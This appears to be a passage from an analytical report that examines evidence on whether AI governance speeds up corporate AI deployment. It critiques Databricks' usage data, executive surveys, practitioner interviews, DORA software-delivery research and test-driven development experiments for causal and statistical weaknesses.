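
The sixfold figure for evaluation tools could also reflect which companies use them rather than what the tools do. Wiley told SiliconANGLE that companies underuse evaluations because "they're hard". If so, the companies that do use them probably have stronger engineers, who would launch more projects anyway.

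Wiley also described reverse causation. He called governance "a trailing behavior" that tends to follow adoption, and said companies begin to worry about it once they have built enough AI "that it starts to get nerve-wracking". In the report, Databricks calls governance "the precondition" for deploying agents on a large scale.

### The case for taking the figure seriously

Both statements could be true, because a company might launch its first few harmless projects without governance and then find that it needs governance to go further.

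TechTarget's *Good governance key to reducing high AI project failure rate* (2026) has Wiley's best account of how this happens. He says chief information officers ask whether they can control an AI system, whether it works and what it costs. Nobody worries much about a program that sorts emails, but an agent that answers employees' questions about personnel matters might show one of them the chief executive's W-2, the American tax form that states a person's pay. Unless the people building the agent can guarantee that it shows each employee only what that employee is allowed to see, they may never get permission to launch it.

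This is a real causal mechanism, and it is probably common in banks and hospitals, which are regulated and hold a lot of confidential data. The right controls could allow such a company to run several sensitive projects when it would otherwise run none. But those controls don't have to come from Databricks, and a bank that built its own would appear in the data as a company without governance.

A precondition also isn't responsible for everything that follows from it. The personnel agent needs clean data, a budget and a working model, and the project would fail if any one of them were missing. If we credit governance with the entire launch, we have to credit each of the others with all of it too.

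Wiley's own success story, the car-shopping website Edmunds.com, illustrates the difficulty. Edmunds had data scattered across unconnected systems and built a chat system that could reach all of it. Wiley credits the governance layer with both protecting the data and making it easier to find. Making data easier to find may well be the larger benefit, but it comes from organizing data, not from overseeing AI.

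The other good argument for the Databricks figure is that it rests on usage records. Executives who answer surveys have reasons to flatter their companies, and many don't know what their staff have built. Dataiku (2026), which sells a rival AI platform, quotes a survey in which 81 percent of business leaders were satisfied with their AI guardrails while 37.1 percent admitted that their governance was inconsistent. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18 percent gave both answers. Databricks' records are free of that kind of error, so they are a good source for how many projects its customers run, but they are no better than a survey for explaining why some customers run more than others.

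### How an association became a cause

A few reports were careful to describe the findings as a correlation. IT Brief New Zealand reported that, according to Databricks, governance practices "correlate" with more projects in production. SiliconANGLE also reported a strong correlation, but compared users of governance tools with "the average firm" instead of with non-users. In the example of the useless tool, the average company has 3.1 projects, so changing the comparison group would alone reduce the ratio from 12 to less than 5.

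Other outlets went further. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology executives, called governance "a key driver for AI adoption" and wrote that companies using it move 12 times more projects "from pilot to production". SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks’ State of AI Agents 2026* called the figure "the clearest proof point in the report" and praised companies that treat governance as an accelerator. The same page advertises a talk by a Databricks co-founder at SaaStr's conference.

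Dataiku turned the figure into a full causal story. It describes the Databricks report as independent research, although Databricks sells governance tools, and asks how governance is "producing a 12x multiplier". It answers in four steps:

1. Staff document and test each project as they build it, so a review that would have taken weeks takes hours.
2. Companies no longer have to rebuild projects that fail a later audit.
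3. With one shared system, the tenth agent costs about as much to govern as the first.
4. Managers trust AI with more important work.

Each step is plausible, and the first three look like benefits an adopter would keep for itself. But Dataiku gives no measurements of review times, rebuilding or the cost of governing a tenth agent. It supports its account with further associations from a survey and a forecast by the research firm Gartner. It also says that the companies in the Databricks data run their AI through a single control layer, but Databricks never defined the companies it counted that way.

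These writers went only slightly beyond the original claim, since Databricks had already called governance and evaluation tools "key drivers" of getting AI into production. Wiley later changed both halves of the claim, saying in the TechTarget interview that companies that use a data catalog to manage their agents launch 12 times as many agents as companies that don't. A data catalog is a central register of a company's data and who may use it.

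| Source | Companies credited with the gain | Compared with | What they have 12 times more of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Those actively using AI governance | Not specified | AI projects put into production |
| SiliconANGLE | Those using governance tools | The average firm | AI projects deployed to production |
| CIO Dive | Those actively using AI governance | Their counterparts | AI projects moved from pilot to production |
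| TechTarget (Wiley) | Those managing agents with a data catalog | Those without one | Agents launched |

The catalog version is especially hard to interpret. Databricks' instructions for the deploy() command require programmers to register an agent in Unity Catalog, its data catalog, before putting the agent online. If that registration counts as using the catalog, every company that launches an agent with deploy() is a catalog user by definition.

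### What the dates of adoption could show

Databricks could learn much more from its records by grouping customers by the month they first switched on the gateway. It would count each customer's new projects in the six months before and after adoption, then compare those counts with the counts for customers of similar size, industry and earlier growth that had not yet adopted the gateway. It would need to exclude customers for whom the deploy() command had switched the gateway on.

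The comparison group is essential because almost everyone was building more. Databricks reports that use of multi-agent systems grew 327 percent in four months of 2025. Suppose a retailer launched one project a month before it adopted the gateway and three a month afterwards, while a similar retailer that hadn't adopted it went from one to 2.5 a month over the same period. The first retailer's pace rose by 2 and the second's by 1.5, so the gateway can explain at most half a project a month.

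Several patterns are possible:

- If adopters had already pulled ahead before they switched on the gateway, and their lead then grew no faster than before, governance followed success, as Wiley's remark about trailing behavior suggests.
- If adopters and similar companies grew at the same pace until adoption and adopters then pulled ahead, the gateway probably helped.
- If adopters fell behind afterwards, the gateway probably slowed them down, at least for a while.

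Much of the necessary information exists. Microsoft's configuration guide lists usage-tracking tables that hold a customer's account number, the time of each change to a deployed model and the time of each request. Usage tracking is itself a gateway feature, so Databricks would need other records, such as bills, for the months before a customer adopted the gateway.

Even a sudden rise after adoption wouldn't prove that the gateway caused it. A bank that plans to launch ten agents in September may switch on the gateway in August to prepare. Databricks could address this by using differences in availability unrelated to customers' plans. Its preview documentation lists only seven cloud regions where the gateway worked. If customers in those regions started launching more projects than similar customers elsewhere, the gateway would be a likely cause, unless Databricks had chosen the regions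 where AI use was already growing fastest. A better test would be to offer the paid features free to a randomly chosen half of its non-users and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't.

The 2025 records are more useful for this purpose than newer ones because Databricks has since merged governance with access to the models. Its current product, Unity Gateway, includes models that Databricks' *AI governance with Unity Gateway* describes as ready to use with no setup. Databricks' *Unity Gateway release notes* (2026) announce new models such as GPT-6.2 Astra as available "on Unity Gateway", so a customer may become a user of the governance product just by trying the latest model. The product also now does a good deal besides oversight. *Unity Gateway is Generally Available*, by Nasi, Leone and colleagues, promotes it largely as a way to control spending, so a company that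 adopted it only to cap its AI bill could now count as using AI governance.

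## Executive surveys and interviews

Databricks' usage records show how many AI projects its customers run, but not what those projects earned or how long approval took. Consultancies and software vendors ask executives about this, and since 2025 they have published more than a dozen surveys, mostly of adopters. Some link governance to higher returns, others find that it delays or stops projects, and a few find both.

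### Surveys that link governance to success

The research and advisory company Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 people at organizations with at least 250 employees, in every industry except IT software. Respondents whose organizations regularly audit and assess their AI systems were over three times more likely to report high value from generative AI.

Gartner's release uses both "likelihood" and "odds", which are different measures. If 20 percent of organizations without audits report high value, three times the likelihood would mean 60 percent of organizations with audits do, while three times the odds (3:4 instead of 1:4) would mean about 43 percent.

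A bigger problem is that Gartner counts wider use of AI as part of governance. One of its five recommended practices is to expand generative AI safely beyond low-risk uses and trusted users, and organizations that manage this are 3.3 times more likely to report higher value. But a company that gives a useful tool to 10,000 employees instead of 500 will get more value from it however well it oversees them, so the ratio partly reflects wider use rather than better oversight. Audits may have a milder version of the same problem, since a company has little to audit until it has AI in real use. Organizations that bought governance products from an outside vendor were 1.9 times more likely to report higher value.

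The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Executives whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34 percent more likely to report better revenue growth and 65 percent more likely to report cost savings. Across the whole sample, 54 percent reported better revenue growth. If half the companies had such monitoring, that would work out to about 62 percent of companies with monitoring reporting better growth and 46 percent of those without it, a substantial gap of about 16 percentage points.

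PwC (2025) surveyed 310 US business leaders and reported that 58 percent say responsible AI improves return on investment and efficiency. The survey asked "What do you think are the biggest benefits organizations can gain" from it and let respondents choose as many answers as they liked. Respondents could truthfully choose this answer even if their own company had gained nothing, so the figure doesn't establish PwC's claim that organizations investing in responsible AI "are realizing measurable returns".

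IBM (2026), a survey of 2,000 technology executives, reports the largest multiples. It found that organizations that build control into their AI systems deploy 16 times more AI agents than those that rely on manual governance, and have operating margins 18 percent higher. Both groups have governance, so the survey compares two kinds of it. The automated group would also be expected to have more agents, because a company can review five agents by hand but not 80. According to the method note, IBM sorted organizations partly by their "preparedness and efficiency", so some of the difference in performance may come from the sorting.

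A second IBM survey, of 1,006 executives, uses the same ratio for two different claims. According to the key findings of the IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026), organizations with "orchestration-led governance" (software that coordinates AI systems and enforces rules on them as they run) are 13 times more likely to be scaling AI. According to the foreword, they are "scaling thirteen times faster". If 78 percent of the organizations with this governance and 6 percent of the others were scaling AI, the first claim would be true, but those figures would not show how fast either group was scaling.

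The same survey reports that full orchestration has more than six times the productivity impact of compliance alone. Its chart gives 16 percent to compliance, 31 to transparency, 20 to risk management, 16 to ethical practice and 17 to orchestration. These add up to 100, which is a little over six times the 16 for compliance. If the figures are shares of a total, as the sum suggests, orchestration itself would account for about a sixth of the gain, and the ratio would be the same whether all five practices together raised productivity by 50 percent or 0.5 percent.

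The most useful evidence in that report comes from IBM's measurements of waiting time, not from the survey. IBM replaced several separate processes for approving data with one central system, and the time to process a request fell by 58 percent for outside datasets and 62 percent for internal ones. These results fit the claim that well-designed oversight speeds up approval. But IBM compared its new governance with its own older, slower governance, so the figures don't show that a company with reviews moves faster than one without them.

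The newest survey is also from EY. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 6 percent of the 1,754 business and government leaders who responded, or about 105 people, had monitoring, detection and recovery covering most or all of their AI agents. Of that group, 64 percent named savings of time or money on tasks as a leading benefit of agents, compared with 39 percent of the rest. These answers give some indication of how savings compare with other benefits, but little indication of how large the savings are.

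In the group with full controls, 54 percent were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33 percent of the others. Controls could have given managers the confidence to hand over more work, or companies that had already decided to hand over their payments could then have bought controls.

### Surveys in which governance slows or stops projects

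Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* (2026) draws on responses from 200 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees, half leaders and half practitioners who build or run AI systems. Zapier sells software that automates work across applications. Among the leaders, 99 percent said governance or risk reviews delay AI projects, and 93 percent said governance at least occasionally keeps a project from reaching production.

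In a 2026 survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, 96 percent of 1,200 decision-makers said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the past year, according to EconoTimes. That figure could be this high even if governance rarely slows or complicates a project. If each of a company's 30 initiatives had an independent 10 percent chance of being slowed by reviews, the chance that at least one was slowed would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent.

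The practitioners Zapier surveyed gave more informative answers. Two-thirds said that governance delays add at least nine hours a month to their work, a third said at least 17, and 16 percent said at least 33. Even if each of them lost only the minimum for their range, and the remaining third lost nothing, the average would be about 11 hours, or 7 percent of a 160-hour month. This is probably high for employees in general, because Zapier surveyed only people with some responsibility for governance. But the lost time is real, and the favorable surveys leave it out.

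Respondents to other surveys also reported tension between governance and speed. In OneTrust's *The 2025 AI-Ready Governance Report* (2025), 70 percent of 1,250 IT decision-makers said their ability to govern AI often conflicts with the speed of AI projects. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 75 percent of executives in a third IBM survey had seen governance, risk or compliance delay action based on AI.

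These findings don't show that the delays were a mistake. Reviews are supposed to stop bad projects, and a survey count of stopped projects doesn't show how many were bad. The leaders Zapier surveyed didn't seem to regret the tradeoff, since 61 percent preferred slower adoption with stronger controls to faster adoption with more risk.

### Barriers or failures

Grant Thornton's 2026 survey appears on both sides of the argument. The firm asked 950 business leaders to name up to three organizational causes of disappointing results from AI. Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* reports the most common answer, at 46 percent, as "governance or compliance barriers", while Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) calls it "governance and compliance failures".

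Executives who ticked that box could have meant either barriers or failures. A company held back by barriers may have too much governance, or the wrong kind, while one held back by failures has too little. Grant Thornton, which sells governance services, takes the answer to mean failures and recommends more governance. Puthiyamadam's remark that companies with governance are moving faster comes from the same report.

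The survey's main evidence for his view is that 58 percent of organizations with fully integrated AI report revenue growth from it, compared with 15 percent of those still running pilots. But this compares organizations by how much AI they use, not by how well they govern it, and a pilot with 50 users is too small to add much revenue. The only link to governance is the organizations' own confidence, which no audit tested. Of the fully integrated organizations, 74 percent were very confident they would pass an independent AI audit, compared with 7 percent of those in the pilot stage.

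Grant Thornton surveyed each organization only once, in February and March 2026, so it has not tested its claim that these are "the same organizations at different stages of the same journey". Some of the companies now running pilots may never integrate AI, and those that do may have little in common with the current leaders. To learn whether governance came first, researchers would have to survey the same 950 people again in a year or two.

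### What companies do when they are in a hurry

Two further EY surveys asked what companies do, which is harder to embellish than a general opinion of governance. EY (2026) surveyed 500 leaders at large US technology companies in early 2026. Eighty-five percent said their organization prioritizes speed to market and manages risks as the technology develops, while 15 percent said it prioritizes exhaustive vetting before launch. The leaders also estimated that 52 percent of department-level AI projects run without formal approval or oversight.

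The 85 percent figure partly reflects the options respondents were given. The alternative to speed was "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment", which few companies would claim to practise in any part of their business. A retailer that tests its refund agent for two weeks and then launches it with a $50 limit would probably have to answer that it puts speed first.

The September survey covered 202 senior AI decision-makers at large, publicly traded US companies. According to EconoTimes, 98 percent of the companies had a formal AI governance policy, but 47 percent had bypassed the governance process for an urgent deployment. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, also reports that they did so to deploy AI faster.

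I find no better evidence in these surveys against the simple claim that governance speeds up deployment.

These companies evidently expected the review to delay the launch, since people in a hurry don't skip a step that saves them time. Executives probably didn't exaggerate the admission, because it is unflattering. However, a single bypass was enough to count, and a review that delays one launch may still save time later by preventing a rebuild. The delay also had a benefit, since 92 percent of companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*).

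### When one person rates both cause and effect

In nearly all the favorable surveys, the same person rates both the company's governance and how well its AI is doing. An executive's general optimism or pessimism tends to shift both ratings in the same direction. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it can produce a correlation between two unrelated things.

Suppose 1,000 executives answer a survey, half of them optimists and half pessimists. The two groups' companies are equally good on average, and monitoring has no effect on revenue. Among the optimists, 80 percent say their company monitors AI in real time and 70 percent say AI has improved revenue growth. Among the pessimists, the figures are 30 and 40 percent. Within each group, the two answers are unrelated.

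| | Say they monitor | Of these, report better growth | Say they don't monitor | Of these, report better growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbeat executives | 400 | 280 | 100 | 70 |
| Gloomy executives | 150 | 60 | 350 | 140 |
| All executives | 550 | 340 (62%) | 450 | 210 (47%) |

Executives who report monitoring are 32 percent more likely to report better growth, almost the same as EY's 34 percent. Mood alone produced this gap. A halo effect can easily create a difference as large as EY's, though this doesn't prove that one did.

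Executives may also not know what controls they have. The 975 respondents who answered EY's questions about monitoring also tried to match controls to five AI risks. On average, only 12 percent answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11 percent.

The leaders and practitioners Zapier surveyed disagree about what happens when governance holds up a project. Among leaders, 44 percent said teams wait for approval. Only 19 percent of practitioners said they pause work until it meets requirements, while 45 percent said they put exceptions or temporary controls in place. The two groups chose from somewhat different lists of answers and did not necessarily work for the same companies. Even so, a survey of leaders alone would probably overstate how closely staff follow the rules.

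Researchers could avoid much of this by getting their data on oversight and business results from different sources. They might ask the risk department about monitoring, then take revenue from the published accounts or launch dates from project records.

### Samples, comparisons and sponsors

The results of an executive survey also depend on who agrees to answer. EY reports a margin of error of 4 percentage points for its survey of 500 technology leaders, but that figure covers only random sampling error. A research company ran the survey online for EY, which doesn't explain how the company found the respondents. If AI enthusiasts are more willing to respond, the error could be far larger than 4 points, and a bigger sample wouldn't reduce it.

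Screening can also bias a sample. Zapier excluded companies that had no AI or only experimental pilots, so its survey would miss any company where governance had stopped every project, as well as any where every project had failed for lack of governance.

EY's 2025 survey covered ten governance measures and at least five business outcomes, which makes at least 50 possible comparisons, but the press release gives the size of only two. With 975 respondents, a 16-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but the largest of 50 gaps is likely to be an overestimate. If all 50 true gaps were 10 points and each estimate had an independent error of about 3 points, the largest estimate would typically be about 17. A table of all the gaps would let readers judge whether the published ones are exaggerated.

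Finally, most of the sponsors sell what their surveys recommend. EY, PwC and Grant Thornton advise companies on AI governance, and IBM sells both advice and software. A survey can help sell these products whether it finds governance profitable or slow. OneTrust and Zapier, for example, report that governance slows companies down, but they blame manual and outdated governance and offer software to replace it. In *AI will create enormous value. Governance will decide who captures it*, an article it paid to place in Fortune, OneTrust promises to help organizations "move fast".

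### How wrong people can be about speed

Even people with nothing to sell can misjudge whether something made them faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in a 2025 randomized trial of AI coding tools, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by Becker, Rush and colleagues. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

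Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20 percent, but tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

The trial was small, tested tools that are now badly out of date, and did not study governance. It matters here because the programmers got the direction of the effect wrong, even though they had done every task themselves and had just finished. An executive who says in a survey that governance made the company faster is usually judging many projects run by other people, with no ungoverned version of the company for comparison. The same goes for a practitioner who estimates that reviews take nine hours a month.

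METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), found signs that later tools save time. For programmers who returned from the first trial, tasks with AI took an estimated 18 percent less time, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. So the slowdown in the first trial no longer describes AI coding tools, but the finding that people misjudged their own speed still stands. The follow-up also shows that selection effects can occur in a randomized trial when participants choose which tasks to enter.

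### The 95 percent figure

Weak surveys can also make AI look worse than it is. The claim that 95 percent of corporate AI pilots fail spread widely in 2025, and the Databricks report presents a version of it as the problem that governance tools solve. The claim comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA, who interviewed people at 52 organizations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

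For AI tools built for a particular task, the authors report that 60 percent of organizations had evaluated one, 20 percent had reached a pilot, and 5 percent had put one into successful use. The remaining 95 percent includes the many organizations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, 25 percent succeeded and 75 percent failed. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40 percent of organizations having deployed them.

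The report also counted a tool as successful only if users or executives considered its effect on productivity or profit both marked and lasting, so a tool with modest or short-lived benefits could count as a failure. The sample was neither random nor large, and Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, the kind of technology that the report presents as a way forward. The surveys that favor governance have much the same weaknesses. If these are reasons to dismiss EY's 34 percent, they are also reasons not to cite the 95 percent as evidence that companies need oversight.

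### What practitioners say in interviews

Interviews involve fewer people than surveys, but a researcher can ask how a decision was made and follow up on a vague answer. They also reach the staff who do the work. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. They found that companies usually acted on responsible AI in reaction to outside pressure, such as bad publicity or regulation.

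For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work on AI ethics in the technology industry. They struggled to get attention for their work in companies organized around product launches. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and the benefits of ethics work are hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships the work depended on.

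If oversight reliably paid for itself within a budget year, these employees should have found it easier to win support. Their difficulties could mean that oversight doesn't pay, or that it does and managers can't see it, a mistake Porter thought regulation could correct. In both cases, a legal requirement gives staff an argument for funding that doesn't depend on proving a return. The interviewees have an interest in regulation, since it would make their jobs more secure. But they have just as much reason to tell their employers that safety is profitable, and they mostly describe struggling to be heard.

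## Software testing and release controls

Programmers have debated for decades whether checks slow them down, and they have studied the question far more than AI managers have. Their experience is the closest precedent for the claim that oversight speeds up AI. This precedent applies mainly to AI adopters, because the teams studied were mostly building ordinary business software.

### From error to repair

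Suppose a programmer edits the retailer's refund code and accidentally makes it refund shipping charges twice. The retailer pays about 3,300 refunds a day, so with no checks, the accounts department might notice only after a month, when 100,000 refunds have gone out. By then the programmer is busy with something else and has to search through everything anyone has changed since.

Software teams use four controls to shorten that delay:

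- **Automated tests** are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. A test that returns a $40 coat with $5 shipping and expects $45 will fail within seconds, while the programmer still has the code open.
- **Continuous integration** means that a server combines everyone's edits, usually several times a day, and runs all the tests on the result. It catches faults that appear only when two people's edits meet, and the culprit must be among the last few hours' work.
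- **Staged release** sends a new version to a small share of users before the rest. If 1 percent of shoppers get it on the first day, the retailer overpays about 33 refunds instead of 3,300.
- **Rollback** restores the previous version, often within minutes. The overpayments stop before anyone has worked out what caused them.

These controls also take time. Somebody has to write the tests, everyone waits while they run, and a staged release postpones the full launch.

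On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. Withdrawing the update did not fix them, and technicians had to repair many by hand. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages to limit the damage a faulty one can do.

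### Speed and stability in the DORA surveys

The best-known evidence that speed and safety go together in software comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that Google bought in 2018. It has surveyed software professionals almost every year since 2014. In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023), respondents fell into four groups:

| Group | Share of respondents | How often they release | Time from finished edit to release | Releases that fail | Time to recover |
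|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 18% | On demand | Under a day | 5% | Under an hour |
| High | 31% | Daily to weekly | A day to a week | 10% | Under a day |
| Medium | 33% | Weekly to monthly | A week to a month | 15% | A day to a week |
| Low | 17% | Weekly to monthly | A week to a month | 64% | One to six months |

The fastest teams had the fewest failed releases, meaning releases that needed immediate repair. By 2019, DORA had found this pattern six years in a row, and it concluded that speed and stability "are outcomes that enable each other".

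DORA's main explanation is that good teams release small changes, which are easier to understand and to undo. Small releases are also less likely to contain a fault. Suppose two teams each make 100 edits a month, and each edit has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault. If one team releases everything at the end of the month, the chance that its release contains at least one fault is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If the other team releases five edits on each of 20 working days, the chance for each release is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent.

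Those are almost exactly DORA's figures for the low and elite groups, yet both teams give customers an average of one faulty edit a month. The daily team has an advantage in finding the fault, because it has five edits to search instead of 100. But its programmers make just as many mistakes, so a low failure rate per release is partly a result of releasing often.

Batch size may not fully explain why releases fail. The medium and low groups are both slow and report the same release frequency and delay, but the low group's releases fail four times as often.

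Part of the link between speed and stability also came from how DORA defined stability. Harvey (2026) recounts in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that DORA long measured stability by the share of releases that fail and the time a team takes to recover. Recovery time is itself a kind of speed, and DORA reclassified it as a measure of speed in 2024. The failure rate, the better measure of stability, did not correlate significantly with the other measures in 2014.

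DORA's groups also need careful interpretation. RedMonk's *DORA Report 2024* (2024) explains that DORA forms them with cluster analysis, a statistical method that sorts similar answers together, rather than setting the standard for "elite" in advance. The thresholds therefore change from year to year, and in 2022 there was no elite group. Because the method uses failure rates to form the groups, it is unsurprising that the groups differ in their failure rates. If a teacher sorts pupils by their maths and French marks together, the top group will probably be good at both, even if the two subjects are unrelated.

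Still, a strong trade-off between speed and stability should have produced a large group of fast teams with many failures, and for years none appeared. Then in 2024 the medium group reported that 10 percent of its releases failed, compared with 20 percent for the high group, which releases more often. DORA's Nathen Harvey told RedMonk that the measures still correlated within each group. Even if they do, a company choosing between the two ways of working would care about the difference between groups.

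HackerNoon published a broader critique. DORA relies on subjective surveys and does not publish its raw data, so outsiders cannot check how much of the pattern is a halo effect like the one in executive surveys. DORA's former sponsor, the automation company Puppet, and its current one, Google Cloud, also profit when companies release software more often. The critique goes too far in describing all of DORA's outcome measures as measures of speed, since one of them is the failure rate. But it gives a good counterexample in aircraft software, which is highly reliable and seldom updated.

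### Approval boards

Many companies require a committee, often called a change advisory board, to approve each change before release. Its members usually come from outside the team that wrote the code. Forsgren, Humble and Kim, who founded DORA, found in their book *Accelerate* (2018) that outside approval correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery, but not with the failure rate. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes them as calling such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

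In 2019, DORA again found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* explains how an approval board could make failures worse. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. If a release then goes wrong, managers often add another approval, which makes the next batch even larger.

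The result on speed is easy to believe, because a board that meets once a week delays the average change by three and a half days before review begins.

The result on failures is weaker because companies don't adopt approval boards at random. Suppose a bank's payment system is so complicated that 20 percent of its releases would fail without a board, and the board cuts this to 15 percent. A shopping site with simpler software has no board, and 15 percent of its releases also fail. A survey of the two would find no link between boards and failures, although the board prevents a quarter of the failures the bank would otherwise have. Companies that add approvals after a bad year would also make boards look less effective than they are.

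Company size may also explain some of the slowness. Little (2019) notes in *Key Findings for Database Professionals from the Accelerate State of DevOps Report* that organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones in the 2019 survey. Large organizations probably have more boards, but they also have older software and more departments that must agree.

DORA recommends that a colleague on the team review each change as part of daily work, with automated tests to catch routine faults. This can also satisfy rules against people approving their own changes. Review speed seems to matter a good deal, since DORA found that teams with faster code reviews had 50 percent higher software delivery performance in 2023. That figure is partly circular, because the performance score counts the time from change to release, which includes some of the wait for review.

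Boards that review only risky changes appear to harm delivery performance less than boards that review every change. *Accelerate* reports no significant correlation between limiting review to risky changes and delivery performance. That fits the BCG adviser's recommendation to approve low-risk uses of AI automatically.

### When AI writes the code

AI tools have given software teams an unplanned test of what happens when they produce code faster but don't check it faster. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI use was associated with a 1.5 percent drop in the amount of software delivered and a 7.2 percent drop in stability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that people who used AI more now reported faster delivery, but still reported more failures and unplanned repairs.

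The same report calls the trade-off between speed and stability "a myth", because almost 40 percent of respondents belong to groups that do well on both. These findings are compatible, because a team can be fast and reliable if its tests and release system are good enough, but will break more things if it speeds up without improving them. The finding that speeding up can break more things is more useful to a manager who is about to do so. Another 15 percent of respondents were in a group DORA calls "stable and methodical", which delivers more slowly but has high-quality work and little burnout, so speed is evidently not necessary for good software.

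DORA measured the use of AI partly by asking people how much they trust its output. Enthusiasts would score high on that question and probably also rate their own productivity highly, which makes the favorable results suspect. The result on instability is harder to dismiss, because enthusiasts had no obvious reason to report more failures. DORA also found no support for the argument that failures matter less when AI can repair them quickly. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

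The survey dates from the summer of 2025, when 61 percent of respondents had never used AI as an agent that edits code on its own. More recent evidence comes from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for other firms. Its newsletter *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analyzes more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Builds were succeeding more often than at the start of the year, and teams were fixing broken ones sooner, but most teams were not shipping any faster. The number of unfinished lines of work active on a typical day had risen by 40 percent since the first quarter.

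Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, found a similar pattern earlier. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that programmers with AI assistants finished 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more proposed edits, while their organizations' overall delivery stayed flat. Both companies sell remedies for the problem they describe, but they measured it from records rather than opinions.

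People who build AI tools report the same bottleneck. In a June 2026 talk relayed in O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, an engineering director at Anthropic, said that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, code review and security now do. O'Reilly quotes no survey on this point. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey report from a qualitative analysis of software engineers that the time they save on writing code often goes into auditing and verifying it.

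If checking is the bottleneck, a team can make its checks faster or skip some. Both speed up delivery at first, but skipping checks leads to more repairs later. Since 2024, DORA has tracked the share of a team's releases made only to fix something that went wrong. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) argues that hidden faults in AI-written code would raise this share, because many of them do not cause a failure on the day of release.

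DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) shows how to price that trade-off, using invented figures. In its example, AI lets a company with $100 million in revenue ship six more features a year, which bring in almost $1 million. Releases rise from 50 to 56 a year, and the share that fail rises from 5 to 6 percent. Each failure takes four hours to repair, at $100,000 an hour. The expected annual cost of downtime therefore rises from $1 million to $1.34 million, and the increase equals about a third of the new revenue. The example also values programmers' saved time at $11 million, which would make the downtime a minor expense. A company with costlier outages or smaller savings could reach the opposite conclusion.

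### Experiments on writing tests first

None of these surveys isolates the effect of testing. Experiments and field studies on test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test before the code that has to pass it, have come closer.

*Realizing Quality Improvement Through Test Driven Development* (Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues, 2008) compared three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that used test-driven development, each with a similar project at the same company that did not. The four teams had 40 to 90 percent fewer defects before release for the same amount of code. Their managers estimated that the method added 15 to 35 percent to initial development time.

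Those are large gains in quality, but four teams are a small sample, and chance did not decide which teams used the method. A team willing to try it may have been more careful to begin with. Experiments avoid that problem, although most use short exercises:

| Study | Participants | Quality | Time or productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| George and Williams, 2004 | 24 professionals working in pairs | Passed 18% more of the researchers' tests | Took 16% longer |
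| Nagappan and colleagues, 2008 | Four industrial teams, not randomized | 40–90% fewer defects | 15–35% longer, by managers' estimates |
| Rafique and Mišić, 2013 | 27 earlier studies combined | Small improvement | Little or no overall effect |
| Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2016 | 21 graduate students | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The measured benefit of writing tests first depends partly on what the control group does. George and Williams asked their control group to write automated tests after finishing the code, but most didn't, so their experiment partly compares testing with not testing. The 2016 experiment compared tests written first with tests written afterwards and found no advantage in writing them first, though with only 21 students it could easily have missed a modest effect.

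Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (*A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, 2017) studied how 39 professionals worked on 82 tasks. Those who worked in short, even steps did better on quality and productivity. Whether they wrote the test before or after the code made no important difference. The finding on short steps agrees with DORA's emphasis on small changes, and it comes from observed work instead of a questionnaire.

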